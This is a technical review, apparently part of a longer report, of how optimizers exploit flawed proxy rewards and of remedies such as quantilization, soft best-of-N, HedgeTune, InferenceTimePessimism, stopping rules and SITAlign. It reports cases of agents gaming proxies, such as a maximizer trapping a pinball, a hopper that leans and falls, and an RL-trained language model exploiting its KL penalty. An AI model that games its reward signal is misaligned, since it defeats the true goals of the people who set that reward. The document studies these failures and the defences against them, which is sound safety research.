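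The same difficulty arises when an agent must keep moving to collect reward and so has to choose among whole policies. If many routes pass through one corrupt state, the top-scoring policies may all get their reward from it, and choosing randomly among them gives no protection. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general agent that samples only among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. This agent must first estimate the value of every fixed policy, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ of them on a grid of 25 tiles with five possible actions on each. The researchers describe the definition as suitable for theoretical purposes only.

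They speculate about how quantilizing would work in a real game, but did not test it. In a boat race where an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, circling scored only about 20 percent more than a winning strategy. A quantilizer might therefore have to give up only about a fifth of the score to choose from a large range of ways to win.

### Imitating the best human plays

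Carey tested the method on games and a simulated robot, using recordings of people playing as the base pool. The three tasks are standard ones with changed rewards.

| Task | Recorded plays | Proxy | True reward | What the maximizer learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to a finish line | 901 | How far to the right the car is | −1 for every step taken | Stay on the right-hand hill without finishing |
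| Hopper: make a one-legged robot hop forward | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance covered | Lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between the upper-right bumpers | Trap the ball between those bumpers |

The experimenter played Mountain Car by hand, and Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper plays in about four hours. (Their counts, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735, which is 100 fewer than the stated total.) The pinball games came from an existing collection of human Atari play.

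To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the plays by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy the players' actions in them. The imitation baseline copied all the plays. The maximizers were standard reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy. Carey's description of the methods gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Each result comes from five training runs with different random seeds.

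In all three tasks, the maximizer got a high proxy score but a low true reward, and the quantilizers got more true reward. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true for the maximizer but not for imitation. The only value of q that clearly beat imitation, 0.01 in Hopper, is also outside the range given in the methods.

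### Why the guarantee did not predict the winner

Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the conditions of the theorem that favours quantilizing. The bumper trick can lower the true reward but never raise it, so the proxy reward for a play is never lower than the true reward. In the other two tasks, the proxy can be too high or too low by any amount. Imitation has the best worst case in both, although quantilizing did best in one of them, Hopper.

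A quantilizer's guarantee sets a floor that is higher than an imitator's only if selection raises the proxy score by enough. If the quantilizer scores no higher than the imitator on the proxy, its floor is lower, because the guarantee allows hidden harm to grow by a factor of up to 1/q. Carey found that proxy scores rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, but found no clear trend in Video Pinball.

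The missing trend also suggests that the network failed to reproduce the selected games. The top 1 percent of recorded games necessarily scored higher than the average game, so an exact quantilizer would also have scored higher. A likely cause is a shortage of data, since 1 percent of 380 games is about four, very few for a network that has to learn from screen images. The same fraction leaves about nine plays in Mountain Car and 38 in Hopper.

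Hopper was also a favorable test because, among the human plays, leaning forward went with good hopping. The plays with the most lean were therefore better than average by the true measure too. The maximizer went outside the range where this held and fell over, while copying the top 1 percent of human plays stayed within what people had done and kept the benefit. The theorem covers the worst arrangement of hidden errors, and the errors in Hopper were less harmful than that.

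Random choice probably had little to do with the Hopper result, though. The players could push each of the robot's three joints forward or backward with full force, or leave it alone. The trained networks estimated how likely each of these options was, and the agent applied the average force instead of choosing one at random. If half the selected players had pushed a joint forward and half had pushed it backward, the agent would have left it still. The agent could also apply forces that no player's keys could produce. The cap does not cover those actions because they have probability zero in the pool. The Hopper result is better evidence for learning from a filtered set of demonstrations than for drawing at random from one.

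Most of the benefit in Carey's tests therefore came from staying near human behaviour. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, imitation accounts for the whole improvement over the maximizer, and selecting plays by the proxy slightly reduced it. In Hopper, selection helped substantially only at the strictest setting. The grid had no human demonstrations, so any gain the quantilizing agent made there over choosing a tile at random came from selection. Neither experiment included an agent that maximizes the proxy plus a bonus for resembling the demonstrations, so they cannot show whether quantilizing works better than that more common remedy. They also did not include anyone who knew the rule and could plant false rewards in response.

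### Later work, and imitators that are wrong about people

Nobody seems to have published a replication of either experiment. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cited only Taylor's original paper and these two experiments for quantilization in its review of related research. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) also studied false rewards on a grid, but with a different remedy. Its agent looks for rewards implausibly far from those of nearby states and replaces them with a limit calculated from those states. The comparison agents learned from either the corrupt reward or the true one, and none of them quantilized. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at quantilizing in 2017, for planning inside a learned model of the world, without much analysis of why it worked.

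Cohen and colleagues found a weakness in the part of the method that contributed most to Carey's results. An agent usually stays close to an imitation of trusted people, because it cannot sample directly from what the people themselves would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator has to be uncertain what they would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. A reward-seeking agent can then choose those actions while staying close to the imitator. More training data does little to fix this. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events the imitator has never seen keep occurring, and that after one of them a nearly reward-maximizing policy can remain within a modest KL divergence of an ideal imitator.

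They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The base model rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the trained model exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and think present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but there is no practical version to test yet.

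Cohen and colleagues studied a KL penalty, but a quantilizer can run into the same problem. Suppose an imitator gives a 1 percent probability to something no person would do, and the proxy rates it above everything else. A draw from the top 1 percent of the imitator's outputs will then select it every time. The cap still holds, because it is relative to the imitator's probabilities, not people's. Carey's quantilizers avoided this because the proxy ranked real human plays before any network learned to copy them, so it could not favour the network's mistakes. A system that scores answers after sampling them from a language model can select the mistakes that its scorer overrates.

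## Does choosing less sharply among a model's sampled outputs reduce exploitation of the scorer?

Choosing less sharply reduces exploitation when the scorer is weak and N is large. There is much less evidence that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Most published methods also need something besides randomness, usually a set of true scores for tuning, and part of their benefit comes from that.

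### Best-of-N with too many samples

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, true quality rose and then fell as N increased, while the proxy score kept climbing. The fall can start at a small N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N got worse once N passed 16. The preference labels in that experiment had 25 percent noise, which is about how often human raters disagree.

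Too much selection can also be worse than none. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested the language model Mistral-7B on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, sampling 8,192 answers to each problem. When a small reward model picked the top answer, accuracy was about 12 percent lower than for a single unselected answer, but with a stronger reward model it was about 64 percent higher. The right number of samples therefore depends heavily on the scorer, and an owner who doesn't know how good the scorer is can't assume that a large number is safe.

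### Finding the right amount of selection

Khalaf and colleagues first replace each proxy score with its percentile u in the base pool, where u is between 0 and 1. The percentile of the output that best-of-N returns then has probability density $N u^{N-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as N grows.

One of their examples shows the rise and fall exactly. True quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled so that its highest value is 1. It peaks at the 92nd percentile of the proxy and drops to zero at the very top. The expected true quality under best-of-N is then proportional to

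$$\frac{N}{(N+12)(N+13)}.$$

This gives 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, and 0.32 at N = 80. The average proxy percentile rises from 50 to 99 over the same range.

Someone who has already drawn 80 outputs can reduce exploitation of the scorer by applying best-of-N to only a dozen of them. Alternatively, they can keep all 80 and use soft best-of-N with a lower λ, the setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores.

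Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of samples random. It draws a number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n′ + 1 outputs, and returns the one with the highest score. The returned percentile has density

$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

Best-of-Poisson approximates an ideal distribution that cannot be sampled from directly. For a given KL divergence from the base model, multiplying each output's probability by $e^{\lambda r}$, where r is its score, gives the highest average proxy score. To do this word by word, a language model would have to add up the scores of every possible continuation. Best-of-Poisson gets the same average score with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher, and it has one setting to tune, whereas soft best-of-N has two. But each run still returns the highest-scoring output in its batch, so if μ is too large, true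 quality declines much as it does with best-of-N.

Their tuning method, HedgeTune, chooses N, λ or μ. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. For best-of-N, it looks for the N at which

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the true quality at percentile u. The left side is the slope of expected true quality as N increases, so it is zero at a peak.

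In soft best-of-N, let $p_i$ be the probability of choosing candidate i, $u_i$ its proxy percentile, and $\bar u$ the average of these percentiles, weighted by $p_i$. As λ increases, $p_i$ changes at the rate $p_i(u_i-\bar u)$, so probability moves from candidates below the average to those above it. This improves true quality as long as higher-scoring candidates in the batch still tend to be better. HedgeTune therefore looks for the λ at which the covariance between true quality and proxy percentile, averaged over many batches, is zero.

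Finding the best N is simple if expected true quality has only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that under best-of-N and best-of-Poisson, expected true quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples increases, for any bounded true quality function. This claim is too general. Suppose true quality is 1 for outputs in the bottom half of the proxy ranking and for those between the 98th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 for all others. Expected true quality under best-of-N is then $0.5^N + 0.999^N - 0.98^N$, which falls from 0.52 at N = 1 to 0.12 at N = 5, climbs to 0.81 around N = 150, and then falls towards zero. The error in the proof is that it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The conclusion does hold if true quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises, as in the earlier example. An owner who isn't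 sure that it does should check a wide range of N and not stop at the first peak.

The theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues report that this makes λ much harder to tune, and that simple estimators become numerically unstable.

The true scores are needed only once, for calibration, so they might come from a stronger AI judge or a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every output. But such a judge is also a proxy, and HedgeTune finds the point where quality peaks by the judge's scores. If the judge also overrates padded answers, the tuned setting will let them through. The best setting may also differ from prompt to prompt, and a single calibration gives only an average.

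### Tests with known true scores

In the first of their two tests, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built errors into the proxy. They had a small Pythia language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true quality of each summary. The proxy matched those scores except in the top 5 percent, where the researchers reversed the relationship so that better summaries got lower proxy scores.

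When N was about 50 or more, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N with the same N. True reward here is the probability that the chosen summary's true score beats that of a random summary by at least 10 percent, so the result doesn't mean that summaries were 10 percent better on average. The comparison also favours soft selection, because the researchers used true scores to tune λ but not to choose the N for best-of-N.

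The second test used errors that arose in training. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had generated 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing chatbots. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores. The researchers then trained much smaller proxy models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by that reward model, with either no label noise or 25 percent label noise. They trained each proxy version four times and tested it on 800 of the prompts.

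Quality fell more clearly with noisy labels and with less training data. Where it fell, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the same maximum as the other two methods, then stayed nearly level as N grew. So softening prevented most of the loss in quality from choosing too large an N, but it did no better than best-of-N with the right N.

With some of the proxies, any selection at all lowered true quality, so the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the scorer. In other runs, true quality stayed flat or declined at small and medium N, then suddenly rose at large N. Someone who stopped increasing N at the first decline would have missed that improvement. Khalaf and colleagues call this late rise "reward grokking" and leave the explanation to future work.

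### Accepting outputs above a moving cut-off

Huang and colleagues explain mathematically why N is a poor control. They compare best-of-N with some better way of answering, and bound how far its expected true quality falls short. Up to a constant, the bound is

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

Here ε is the scorer's typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary outputs, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and C measures how much rarer the better method's answers are in the base pool. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second grows because the batch is also more likely to include rare outputs where the scorer may be badly wrong. With the best N, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, and Huang and colleagues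 prove that best-of-N can't improve on that rate in general.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses N only to set the amount of computation and a separate setting, β, to control how cautious the choice is. It works in three steps:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find a cut-off τ such that the weights $\max\{0,(r_i-\tau)/\beta\}$ average 1 over the batch, where $r_i$ is the score of output i.
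3. Go through the outputs in turn, accept each one scoring above τ with probability $(r_i-\tau)/(R_{\max}-\tau)$, and return the first one accepted.

If it accepts nothing, the theoretical version returns an extra unselected draw. In the experiments, the researchers fell back on best-of-N.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.005. The cut-off is then 0.9. An output scoring 0.95 has a 50% chance of being accepted when its turn comes, one scoring 1 is always accepted, and one scoring below 0.9 never is. The average accepted score is about 0.967, compared with 0.95 for a uniform draw from the top tenth. But the cap is looser, because the very best-scoring outputs become 20 times as likely as in the pool, rather than the 10 times of the uniform draw. This cap stays at 20 however many samples are drawn, whereas best-of-N's cap rises with every sample.

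With the right β, the upper bound on the shortfall is proportional to the scorer's error, ε. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, this bound also falls by a factor of 1,000, while the bound for best-of-N falls by a factor of only about 100. But the right β depends on ε and C, which the owner usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with four base models and four reward models, from the small OASST to the much larger ArmoRM. Each cell below gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to an unselected answer, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-N (N = 8,192) second.

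| Base model | OASST | Gemma scorer | Llama scorer | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 / −3.1 | +1.3 / +1.2 | +5.4 / +5.7 | +4.8 / +5.9 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2 / −4.4 | +14.4 / +11.5 | +27.5 / +27.4 | +29.7 / +30.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2 / −12.1 | +25.4 / +22.5 | +57.3 / +58.3 | +53.2 / +63.7 |

The standard errors are about one or two points. With the weakest scorer, best-of-N produced a loss for every base model, while the cautious rule produced a small gain. With ArmoRM, the cautious rule did slightly worse than best-of-N for three models and about ten points worse for Mistral-7B. The pattern was similar for Mistral-7B on MATH, which has harder problems. The cautious rule gained 10 percent with OASST, where best-of-N lost 20 percent, and it gained 91 percent with ArmoRM, compared with 102 percent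 for best-of-N. Results on college mathematics and chemistry questions were mostly too noisy to separate the rules, as were those of a small trial on open-ended chatbot instructions.

The result reversed with ArmoRM because a more cautious selection rule only passes over good answers when the top of the ranking is reliable. For a GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined, the highest-scoring correct answers scored above every incorrect one, so best-of-N would be right whenever N was large enough.

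The table compares a tuned rule with an untuned one, because the researchers chose the best β but fixed N at 8,192. They say that best-of-N performs about as well when N is properly tuned, and they attribute this to the tasks, where each answer is either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal for such tasks. The practical advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is that, for most values of β, its accuracy held up much better as N grew.

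### Does it matter how badly an answer fails?

Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is inferior. They point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the more complicated rule, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. They also object to expected reward as the measure of success, because in open-ended tasks people compare two answers and say which is better, and nobody observes a numerical true reward.

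They therefore measure win rate, the probability that the returned answer beats a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two ordinary answers is better. Under these definitions, they prove that best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N still deteriorates if N is too large, because their bound on its shortfall includes a term proportional to N.

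The two results are compatible because they use different measures of failure. Under win rate, an answer that is slightly worse than its rival counts the same as one that tells the user to mix bleach and ammonia. A rule that returned a slightly better answer 99 times and a disastrous one once would have a win rate of 99 percent. Win rate is a sensible measure of which chatbot people prefer, but it gives little weight to the rare, severe failures that make proxy exploitation dangerous. Where those failures matter, expected reward is the better measure, and the case against best-of-N is stronger.

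Sriraman and Block also propose a replacement that doesn't deteriorate as N grows. It draws N outputs and returns one chosen uniformly from the top N/M, where M stays fixed. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they derive it differently, by finding the distribution that maximizes the average proxy score minus a penalty on any probability that exceeds M times the base model's. The solution is exactly the base model restricted to its top-scoring fraction 1/M. They prove that this rule can have a much better win rate than the idealized form of InferenceTimePessimism, even when both are optimally tuned. But M needs tuning just as N does, and they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where performance doesn't need to hold up as N grows.

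### Penalizing uncertain scores

Another approach still picks the highest-scoring output but corrects the scores first. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this by penalizing unusual outputs. Regularized best-of-N, an older method described in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies*, adjusts the scores using a measure of departure from the base model, either KL divergence or Wasserstein distance.

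Neither method draws at random among its candidates. If the penalty identifies the overrated outputs, there is no need to give up the best of the others. If it misses an exploit that looks ordinary, the rule will return that exploit whenever it has the highest corrected score, while a random draw would return it only some of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* compares selection by the reward model alone, by the penalty alone and by both together on GSM8K and two other reasoning benchmarks. The studies of softer selection don't make this comparison for their own components.

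### Robots choosing among 75 actions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one such model propose up to 75 short action sequences at each decision. A physics simulator acted as the verifier, predicting what each sequence would do over the next five control steps. The score weighted safety and task progress equally. The robot, also simulated, carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then planned again.

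The researchers used 60 cases, made up of 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty. The tasks included placing objects, handing them over and avoiding obstacles or human hands. They ran each case ten times per setting, for 600 episodes, and counted an episode as safely completed only if the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint. They also introduced three kinds of error into the verifier:

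- **Position noise** added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted location of objects.
- **Under-responsive dynamics** made the predicted arm react too weakly to commands.
- **Over-responsive dynamics** made it react too strongly.

With a single candidate, and so no selection, the robot safely completed 43.8 percent of episodes and broke a constraint in 10.3 percent. The table shows the results with 75 candidates. Soft selection picked each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R/\sigma}$, where R is the candidate's score and σ is the typical spread of scores among the candidates at one decision. The researchers tried β = 0.5, 2, 8 and 16.

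| Verifier | Highest score: safe completion | Highest score: violations | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49.8% | 4.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Position noise | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 8.2% |
| Under-responsive | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 5.2% |
| Over-responsive | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 7.2% |

Even with a faulty verifier, choosing the highest-scoring of 75 candidates was a little better on average than not selecting. The faults mainly prevented the safety improvement that an accurate verifier gave. But some tasks did much worse. When the verifier underestimated the arm's response, violations in a banana-placing task rose from 40 percent with five candidates to 80 percent with 50. With position noise, the completion rate for a soda handover fell from 50 percent with five candidates to 10 percent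 with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and each percentage comes from only ten episodes.

Soft selection improved safe completion by more than four points under both dynamics errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive. If the 600 episodes were independent, a difference of 4.3 points would be about one and a half standard errors. Running the same tasks under both rules makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that, but the table shows the best of four settings, which was chosen on the same episodes used to measure the benefit.

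The settings that worked best under the dynamics errors still strongly favored the highest-scoring candidates. At β = 16, a candidate that scores a tenth of σ below the best one is about a fifth as likely to be chosen, and one a full σ below has almost no chance, so randomness mattered only among candidates with nearly equal scores. At β = 0.5, which spreads the choice much more widely, most of the improvement over no selection disappeared.

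Soft selection with a faulty verifier also produced more safe completions than taking the highest score from an accurate one, 53.0 percent against 49.8. Some of the difference may be chance. But the accurate verifier's score is still a proxy, because it covers only the next five steps and the true objective is to finish the whole task safely. Soft selection may have helped by avoiding actions that scored best over five steps but led to trouble later. Khattar and colleagues could check this by testing soft selection with the accurate verifier.

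Softening the selection could correct little of the error from position noise, because that noise is close to independent random error. With such error, the highest-scoring output is still the best guess, and choosing more randomly can't recover the information lost to the noise.

### Why a safety filter missed unsafe actions

An unsafe action can be selected for two reasons. The verifier may predict the violation but score the action's progress highly enough to outweigh it, or it may fail to predict the violation. A filter that rejects every action predicted to be unsafe removes the first mistake but not the second, because it relies on the same faulty prediction.

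Khattar and colleagues tested such a filter on saved decisions from 40 of the 60 cases, with position noise. It kept only the candidates predicted to be safe and chose the one with the most predicted progress. It chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with five candidates and at 161 with 75. Part of this increase may be due to the researchers leaving out decisions at which the filter rejected every option. There were 268 of these with five candidates and none with 75, so the count with 75 included decisions that were probably harder than average.

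The dynamics errors gave a similar result without that complication. The number of unsafe actions that the verifier had wrongly predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 when the dynamics were under-responsive, and from 16 to 42 when they were over-responsive. These counts come from selection by the ordinary weighted score, but the filter would have chosen the same actions. Candidates predicted to be safe all have the same safety score, so any of them that wins on the weighted score must also have the most predicted progress among them.

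Sampling more candidates makes this worse because unsafe actions can be good shortcuts. For example, moving an object straight past someone's hand gets it to its goal sooner than going around. If one candidate in 50 is unsafe but passes the verifier, a batch of five will seldom include one, while a batch of 75 usually will. Choosing the candidate that makes the most progress then favours the unsafe one.

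If the robot instead drew at random from the candidates that pass the filter, its chance of choosing an undetected unsafe action would equal the share of such actions among those candidates, which doesn't grow with N on average. The robot would make slower progress on some tasks, and the study did not test whether the trade-off would be worthwhile.

### Changing the weights on safety and progress

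The researchers also tried to correct the score itself by adapting SLOP, a method that Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino had proposed for language models earlier in 2026. For each kind of verifier error, they looked for the weights on safety and progress that gave the selected actions the highest average score in the accurate simulator.

This worked well on the hardest human-safety tasks with over-responsive dynamics. With 75 candidates, the robot safely completed 43 of 50 episodes, compared with 34 for soft selection with the original weights, and violations fell from six to two. But across all the cases it made little consistent difference. The first figure in each pair below is for soft selection with the original weights, at β = 16.

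| Verifier error | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Under-responsive | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Over-responsive | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

For position noise, the weights that gave the best average reward put zero weight on the safety predictions, and violations went up. The researchers fitted and tested those weights on the same 60 cases, whereas for the dynamics errors they fitted the weights on only three cases and tested them on the other 57.

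Softer selection, rather than the new balance between safety and progress, may explain some of the decline under under-responsive dynamics. The calibrated rule also dropped the division by σ, which made its choices about three to four times less sharp than those of the rule it replaced, and selection that was too soft had already performed poorly in the earlier test.

### What randomness contributes

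In these studies, random choice mainly helps when N is set too high. With a suitable λ or β, an owner can generate more candidates without steadily increasing the influence of the scorer's worst mistakes. This was the only benefit in the AlpacaFarm test, where best-of-N reached the same peak with the right N. The robot results suggest that choosing among near-ties may bring an additional gain, but the tests need to be repeated with settings fixed in advance.

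Calibration means choosing how strongly to select, and it doesn't require randomness. The true scores that HedgeTune uses to find λ can also be used to find the best N for an ordinary maximizer. Without true scores, the owner has to guess, and even a λ near zero is a mistake when the scorer is good. Uncertainty estimates indicate which outputs the scorer is likely to have overrated. Drawing at random doesn't identify those outputs and only limits the harm from any one error.

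There seems to be no published experiment on the simplest rule, a uniform draw from the top k of N sampled outputs. Sriraman and Block analyse it only in theory. InferenceTimePessimism is similar, but it gives more weight to higher-scoring outputs above its cut-off.

In a rough comparison based on the example from Khalaf and colleagues, where true quality peaks at the 92nd percentile, a uniform draw from the top of the pool does better than best-of-N or exponential weighting. Drawing from the top 13.5 percent gives an average true quality of 0.80, while best-of-N reaches at most 0.68 and exponential weighting over a very large batch reaches about 0.66. Those two rules do worse because they give the most weight to the very top, where the outputs are worthless, and still pick many outputs from well below the peak. The uniform draw also does better than best-of-N in the pool of 10,000 options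 with ten exploits at the top, where its best average true value is 95.5, compared with 93.8 for best-of-N.

Both comparisons assume that the owner has found the best cut-off, which requires true scores. Real scorers may also fail in ways that are harder to handle. Researchers could test the rule without generating new text, because the AlpacaFarm data already include 12,600 responses per prompt with true scores.

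## Is a "good enough" score a safer target than the highest score?

A "good enough" target is safer than the highest score when the proxy becomes unreliable mainly at high values, as it did in several language model training runs. Rewards that level off kept those runs from collapsing, but an ordinary run stopped at the right moment produced an equally good model. Rules that accept a good-enough score when choosing an output mostly save computation or trade one score against another, and researchers have done little to test how they affect true quality.

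### Maximizing one score while the others only have to pass

SITAlign, the method introduced in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), applies Simon's idea to chatbots that have several reward models. It maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and requires the others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold. It does this for each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. Let $Q_i(z)$ be the average final score from reward model i if the answer continues with token z. At every step, SITAlign looks for the distribution π over next tokens that solves

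$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[Q_1(z)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[Q_i(z)]\ge b_i \;\text{ for } i\ge 2.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's distribution, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it, and $b_i$ is the threshold for score i. The solution gives each token a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(z)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \lambda_i Q_i(z)\Big),\qquad \lambda_1=1.$$

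The thresholds therefore work by changing the weights $\lambda_i$. If the answer is already expected to exceed the harmlessness threshold, the weight on harmlessness is zero, so extra harmlessness doesn't raise the answer's score. Otherwise, the weight rises. Computing exact weights for every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them.

The researchers used a threshold because of a pilot experiment. They had the model Zephyr-7B-β answer prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for testing safety, and scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. They sorted the answers into six score ranges and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, which suggested that raising scores much above −12 would achieve little.

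In the main test on this dataset, SITAlign beat a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the scores by 22.3 percent in win-tie rate for helpfulness. The win-tie rate is how often GPT-4 rated an answer at least as good as the baseline model's. The weighted sum did better on harmlessness, where SITAlign only had to reach a 50 percent win-tie rate. That is a low threshold, because a method at 50 percent loses half its comparisons. The result shows that giving up surplus harmlessness can increase helpfulness, but a weighted sum with less weight on harmlessness might have done so too.

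None of this measures exploitation directly. SITAlign still maximizes the helpfulness score, so any flaw in that score remains as open to exploitation as before. GPT-4 helped choose the threshold and also judged the results, so both stages would miss a harmful answer that GPT-4 mistakes for harmless. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* itself leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

The pilot figure also applies to answers that nobody had selected for helpfulness. Suppose 5 percent of the answers that pass are harmful, and that these look the most helpful because they comply with dangerous requests. Picking the one that looks most helpful from 20 passing answers would then return a harmful answer 64 percent of the time. The safety filter for robots failed in much the same way.

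The constraint also holds only on average. A token that leads equally often to final scores of −2 and −22 meets a threshold of −12, although half the resulting answers fall well short of it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, LARA, that averages across prompts as well. LARA uses a small set of prompts to find a single weight λ that keeps expected harm within a budget, then ranks answers by reward minus λ times harm. Safe answers to easy prompts can therefore offset harmful answers to difficult ones. Because λ is fixed, making an answer safer raises its score even when it is already far inside the budget, so best-of-N with this score is an ordinary maximizer.

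### Stopping at an answer that is good enough

Best-of-N generates all N answers even when the second one is excellent. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, instead treat each new answer as a box that costs c to open and contains an unknown score. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in the 1970s for known score distributions. The best rule is to stop at the first score v that reaches a threshold τ, where

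$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v-\tau,\,0)]=c.$$

At this threshold, the expected improvement in score from one more answer equals the penalty for generating it. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.005 per answer, the threshold is 0.9. The rule then needs ten answers on average, and the one it returns is equally likely to score anywhere from 0.9 to 1.

That makes it a quantilizer, with the same cap and average number of samples as best-of-10 but a higher average score. The cap also applies to stopping rules in general. If an option has probability p on each draw and a rule makes N draws on average, the option appears pN times on average, so the rule can't return it with probability higher than pN. Drawing fewer samples on average lowers the cap in proportion.

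Real score distributions are unknown and differ between prompts, so a fixed pass mark would be too easy for some and unreachable for others. Kalayci and colleagues use the 99th percentile of each prompt's scores as a benchmark κ, and value an answer with score v at

$$\min\Big\{\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\,1\Big\}.$$

Every answer at or above the benchmark is worth 1, and an answer one point below it is worth about 0.54. The algorithm estimates the benchmark and the stopping threshold from the scores it has seen so far. It errs towards continuing, and when it stops it returns the highest-scoring answer.

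The tests covered 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, with 960 answers for each combination. For targets of 0.75 or higher, the method matched best-of-N with 15 to 35 percent fewer answers. With equal average budgets, it found the higher-scoring answer more than 54 percent of the time at most cost settings.

In all these tests, Kalayci and colleagues measured quality with the same reward model that made the selection, so a padded answer that scored in the top 1 percent would count as a complete success. The 99th percentile may also be much too high a standard. In the example from Khalaf and colleagues where true quality peaks at the 92nd percentile, a random draw from the top 1 percent has an average true quality of 0.16, worse than the 0.19 for an unselected answer. The method reduces computation and somewhat lowers the cap on exploitation, but the owner would need true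 scores to know whether the benchmark is safe.

Stopping rules can also save money when a model repeatedly revises its own answer. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) reports that each revision helps less than the one before, while the cost grows roughly linearly. Stopping at a single optimized threshold consistently beat making a fixed number of revisions.

### What a levelled-off reward changes in training

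Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Unlike selection from a fixed pool, training can make rare answers common, so if the reward model scores padded answers slightly higher, the language model can learn to pad more and more.

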